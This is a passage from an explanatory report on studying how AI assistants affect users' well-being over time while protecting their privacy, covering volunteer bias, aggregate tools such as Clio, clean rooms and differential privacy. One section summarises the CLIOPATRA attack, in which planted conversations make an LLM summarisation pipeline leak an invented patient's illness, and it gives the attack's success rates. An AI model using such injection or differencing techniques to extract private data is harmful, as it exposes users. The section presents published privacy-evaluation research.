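If the developer knows that 20% of its users are lonely, it can correct for their underrepresentation among volunteers by counting each lonely volunteer 2.6 times and everyone else 0.87 times. It could learn the figure from a short anonymous survey with no follow-up, though lonely people may avoid that too. As with weighting for attrition, the correction fails if lonely volunteers differ from the lonely people who refused. People who confide most in the assistant have the most to lose from being studied, and may be the most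 likely both to refuse and to be harmed.

Volunteers may also behave differently because they know that researchers are logging what they type. In a randomised trial both groups know this, so any general effect of being watched on their mood should cancel out. But if logging changes how they use the assistant, it can also change the measured difference between the groups. Suppose people in the invented trial take a third of their personal conversations to another assistant, and harm is proportional to the number they still have with the assigned one. The effect of B then falls from 0.05 to 0.033 SD, and the chance of detecting it falls from 94% to about 65%.

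Researchers can reduce this problem by telling people truthfully that nobody will read their conversations, as the French team could, but they then have to rely on self-reported use.

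## Measuring outcomes without exposing individuals

Researchers can study conversations without reading them or relying on self-reports by using software that processes the conversations and returns only totals or a few labels for each user. They can also leave detailed records where they are stored and request only averages. Keeping less data about each person lowers the risk of exposing them but makes it harder to learn how they changed.

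### Totals without individuals

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, reports on groups of conversations and never on individual users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software groups conversations with similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information.

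In Anthropic's own tests, Clio sorted 19,476 invented conversations by topic with 94% accuracy, and an audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Tamkin and colleagues rely on several overlapping safeguards because mathematical guarantees of privacy are hard to apply to written summaries.

Two outside teams have since tested the protection. In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from results it planned to publish. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they identified nobody but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

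*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a more active attacker. The team ran their own copy of Clio and planted conversations designed to make its summaries reveal an invented patient's illness. The attacker already knew the patient's age, gender and five symptoms. When the copy used Claude models, the attack revealed the illness of 26% of patients in a set of 1,000 other conversations, but only 2% in a set of 100,000. Every answer the attack gave was right. These figures leave out Clio's final check, which the team tested separately and found unreliable.

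Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, partly because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know more than the public, and that only a formal guarantee would be enough.

The attack shows that layered safeguards can fail, but its success rates overstate the risk to a particular user, because the patient's conversation was always in the data. If a company samples 250,000 conversations out of 100 million, any given conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of being included. Following the same accounts for months would remove much of this protection. Anthropic says it would reassess the threats if it supported longitudinal research.

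For now, each study draws a new sample, so it can't show whether the same people changed. Suppose 1,000 of an assistant's 10,000 users are lonely in January. By July the assistant has made another 500 of the original users lonely, but 5,000 new users have joined, none of them lonely. The share of lonely users is 10% on both dates, even though the number of lonely people among the original users has risen by half.

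Keeping one coarse fact about each account, such as when the user signed up, can help separate changes in behavior from changes in who is using the assistant. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. When they grouped users by sign-up date, the rise came mainly from changes within the groups, not from new arrivals. But people leave, so a sign-up group doesn't contain the same active users a year later.

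Totals are enough to show how use changes across a population. In a pilot that Anthropic describes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside teams each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. For METR's study, Anthropic chose a period that included a model release, so METR could compare coding sessions before and after the release. METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time, but people may also have given the new model different tasks.

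Mistakes are hard to find when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic withheld one set of results from a team at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. It also warns that if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. In a long-run comparison, an update to the model that reads the conversations may also change the totals, even if users haven't changed.

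### Labels attached to accounts

To follow the same people over time, researchers need to keep some data linked to each account. In a study that ran alongside its trial with MIT, OpenAI stored only labels describing the conversations, linked to internal account identifiers. For this study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 classifiers, which are instructions for a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support. They ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them.

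The study focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT in its Advanced Voice Mode. One group consisted of people who had ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on at least one day, and the other was a random sample of voice users. In November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups answered a pop-up survey about how they saw ChatGPT.

The researchers could then join the labels to the survey answers. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had a larger share of conversations with signs of emotional use. But this analysis covered only the roughly 400 people who had answered the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English. A study of that size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.14 or more (2.8/√400). The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, and many Advanced Voice Mode users never saw it because that feature was at first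 available only on phones.

Phang and colleagues also used the labels to follow about 6,000 heavy users over three months. Most users rarely or never showed signs of emotional use, while a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. For people with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with each sign. Most lines were flat or falling, but some rose.

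Some of the declines in emotional use may mean little. People entered the heavy-use group after a day of unusually heavy use, and if that day came during a bad week, their emotional use would probably have fallen anyway. For people whose emotional use rose, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something else in their lives caused it. They surveyed people only once, and asked about ChatGPT, not life satisfaction. The study therefore shows how the same people's conversations changed, but not whether their lives got better or worse. A second survey on well-being, linked to the same labels, could begin to address that.

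Labels reveal much less than text, but they aren't anonymous. If a classifier marks a user as lonely on 10 days out of 90, those days are one of more than five trillion possible combinations, so her pattern is probably unique. Anyone who knew which days she had talked to the assistant about being lonely might be able to pick out her record.

### Linking records without releasing them

Some long-run outcomes, such as earnings, are already in other organisations' records. Researchers can link these to assistant use inside a data clean room, a secure system that releases only approved totals. Chatterji and colleagues used one to study the jobs and education of about 130,000 ChatGPT users. An outside company assembled the employment data from public sources. Six of the researchers, and then the outside company, had to approve the code before each analysis. The system released no figure for fewer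 than 100 people, and the company deleted the employment data when the study ended.

A minimum group size does not protect individuals unless someone also checks the queries. A researcher could ask for the average income of 150 nurses and then of the same group without one of them. Both groups meet the minimum, but the researcher can work out the missing nurse's income from the two averages. Percentages can also reveal small counts. In an example from Anthropic, a report on 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration, so the remaining one must have been high.

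Chatterji and colleagues used their clean room to describe users, but a similar system could measure the results of a trial. In the invented trial, the developer could supply each person's assigned version and a tax authority could supply her earnings a year later. The researchers would receive only the averages for groups A and B. Nobody would have to answer a questionnaire, so attrition would be much less of a problem. The standard error for earnings would return to 0.014 SD, from 0.0186 SD when only 60% of group A and 56% of group B responded.

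Linking a survey to official records brings some of the same benefits without a trial. Chatterji and colleagues cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who analysed large surveys of chatbot use together with Danish administrative data on the labour market. Once a worker has reported whether she uses a chatbot, official records can show her later employment even if she ignores every further survey. But linking records doesn't remove confounding, because someone who starts using ChatGPT early may already have been heading for a promotion.

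Official records also cover only what the state has a reason to collect. They could show that the woman who resigned earns less than before, but not whether she is glad she left.

### Donated histories

Data donation can give researchers the most information about each person while letting that person choose what to share. A user downloads her history from an assistant, removes anything she wants to keep private, and sends the rest to researchers, who can then ask her about her life directly, without the company's help. Mitchell and colleagues report that systems for donating anonymised chats are becoming more widely available.

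A donated chat history can cover years, and the user wrote her messages before she knew researchers would see them. It can therefore help answer questions about the order of events, such as whether people mention their friends less often after they start confiding in an assistant. But it won't show how satisfied someone was two years ago unless she happened to say so. It may not record which model wrote each reply, and it won't include conversations she deleted. It also contains details about husbands, managers and friends who never agreed to take part.

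Volunteers may use assistants differently from everyone else. WildChat, a public collection of shared conversations, contains more casual and creative use than Claude's ordinary traffic. In Anthropic's pilot, some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories for Claude users. As in any study of volunteers, people with painful histories may be the least willing to take part.

Companies can also ask volunteers to participate more than once. Anthropic tells people who take part in research interviews that it may compare their answers across studies to see how their views change, and may combine the answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use.

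### Differential privacy

Researchers using any of these methods eventually publish results, and results can expose someone when compared, even if each is harmless by itself. Suppose a company reports 137 lonely users one week and 136 the next. Anyone who knows which user left, and that nothing else changed, can infer that this user was lonely.

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data and the other doesn't. A procedure M that adds random noise before publishing is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

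P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, including one person's data makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. If the published results had a 1% chance of leading an insurer to refuse a woman when her data were left out, including her data could raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. This limit holds whatever else the insurer knows, and even if someone has planted other records in the data. The insurer can still apply a general finding to her, such as that people who use an assistant late at night tend to be lonely.

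A standard way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and sharply peaked at zero. One person can change a count by at most one, so noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough. With ε = 1, the standard deviation is only about 1.4 people.

Repeated measurement requires more noise for the same privacy guarantee, because the factors multiply. If two releases each allow a factor of e^ε, together they allow e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε), so their budgets add. Suppose the developer in the invented trial publishes the number of lonely users every week for 26 weeks, with a total budget of ε = 1 split evenly. Each week gets a budget of 1/26, and the noise in each count has an SD of √2 × 26 ≈ 37 people.

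| | One count with ε = 1 | Each of 26 weekly counts with total ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SD of the noise | 1.4 people | 37 people |
| As a share of 10,000 people | 0.01 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| As a share of 200 people | 0.7 percentage points | 18 percentage points |

If loneliness in group B rises from 10% to 12%, 200 more people are lonely, which is over five times the SD of the weekly noise. But if the harm is limited to 200 recently bereaved users, and loneliness among them doubles from 10% to 20%, only 20 more people are lonely. That is about half the SD of the noise, so the increase would almost certainly be undetectable in the weekly figures.

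Privacy noise barely changes the estimated effect on average life satisfaction if the developer publishes it only once. Adding one person's score changes a group's total by at most 10 points, so with ε = 1 the noise in an average over 10,000 people has an SD of about 0.0014 points, or 0.0007 SD units. That is much smaller than the trial's standard error of 0.014 SD. Each person is in only one group, so the developer can publish both averages without using anyone's privacy budget twice.

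If the developer instead published both averages every week with the same total budget, the smallest effect it could detect in week 26 would rise from 0.04 to about 0.08 SD, so the trial would probably miss the true harm of 0.05 SD. The developer could still survey people every week, as long as it published only one summary at the end.

Rare harms are easier to count in very large datasets. In Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, about 270 showed signs that users had acted against their own values. If each came from a different person, noise of 37 people would make that figure less precise but not meaningless. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, we would expect about two such cases, and even the noise in a single count could hide them. In *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab point out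 that heavy emotional use is concentrated in a small group, so its effects may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages. Added noise also makes such a group harder to study separately.

### Getting more from the budget

A developer can sometimes reduce the noise by changing what it counts. Suppose it wants a running total of users who have ever reported regretting a decision. If it counts each person only in the week she first reports regret, her data affect only one weekly count, and every week can use the full budget of ε = 1. The noise in the sum of 26 weekly counts then has an SD of √2 × √26 ≈ 7 people instead of 37. But this total can only rise, so it doesn't show how many people have stopped feeling regret.

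For much longer series, statisticians add noise to totals for blocks of two, four, eight or more periods and build each running total from a few blocks. With the Laplace noise used here, this method helps only over a thousand or more releases, so it would suit an hourly dashboard better than a 26-week trial.

Researchers have also begun to apply differential privacy to written summaries of chatbot conversations. *Urania* (2025) describes its system as the first to do this. The system groups similar conversations, as Clio does, but with a formal limit on what the output can reveal.

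For a long study, it matters whether such a limit protects one conversation or one person. Suppose a system guarantees ε = 0.1 for each conversation, and a user has 180 conversations over 26 weeks. The guarantee for all her conversations together is only ε = 18, which is almost no protection, because it allows some results to be about 66 million times as likely with her data as without them. The developer could limit how many conversations each person contributes, but the study would then have less information about the heaviest users.

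### When privacy and long-run measurement conflict

The main comparison in the invented trial doesn't require anyone's history. The developer could send one questionnaire link to group A and another to group B, and store each answer with only its group letter. The estimated harm would still be −0.05 SD, with the same standard error. The developer could also count the answers from each link to see whether response rates differed, and calculate Lee bounds.

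Random assignment lets researchers compare groups fairly without knowing people's pasts. An observational study of heavy and light users would need a record of each person's loneliness and use over time, and could still be wrong. A company that avoids randomised trials to protect privacy may therefore end up collecting more personal data and getting a less reliable answer.

Anonymous answers reduce precision somewhat. If scores in week 0 and week 26 have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for each person's starting score would reduce the smallest detectable effect from 0.040 to 0.032 SD. If the developer couldn't match each person's two questionnaires, it couldn't make this adjustment and would need about 56% more people to detect an effect of 0.032 SD. It could match them by storing a random code on each user's device and attaching it to both questionnaires, though people who changed phones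 might lose the code.

Group-level reporting doesn't remove the need for consent. Phang and colleagues believe that users should be told about experiments on their emotional well-being and allowed to choose whether to take part. A user has reason to care about being given a harmful version of the assistant even if nobody can identify her answers.

Other questions can't be answered without individual histories, such as whether B harms everyone slightly or a few people badly. If everyone lost 0.05 SD, 7.4% of people would be more than 1.5 SD below the old average, compared with 7.9% if one person in twenty lost 1 SD and the rest lost nothing. With 10,000 people per group, those two results are too close to tell apart. Measuring the same people repeatedly would make it easier to see whether a few had declined sharply.

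Detecting patterns within one person's life, such as ten weeks of low mood, also requires a history, but that history doesn't have to leave the user's device. Mitchell and colleagues suggest federated logging, in which devices analyse their own data and send back only the results, and local differential privacy, in which each device adds noise to its data before sending it.

The noise is much greater when every device adds its own. With ε = 1, a device can answer "Has this user mentioned low mood for ten weeks in a row?" correctly 73% of the time and incorrectly 27%. Researchers can correct the total because they know these probabilities. But if the true share is 10%, their estimate from 10,000 devices has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.3 if every device answered correctly. The company would also have no reliable way to tell which users needed help.

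A developer could combine anonymous answers from most participants with full histories from those who agree to share them. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 people in the invented trial agree, 1,000 in each group. Comparing only these people would reliably detect a difference of about 0.125 SD or more, so it would probably miss the harm. But if the full trial found that B lowered life satisfaction, the shared histories could help explain why, for example by showing whether people stopped seeing friends before or after they became less satisfied.
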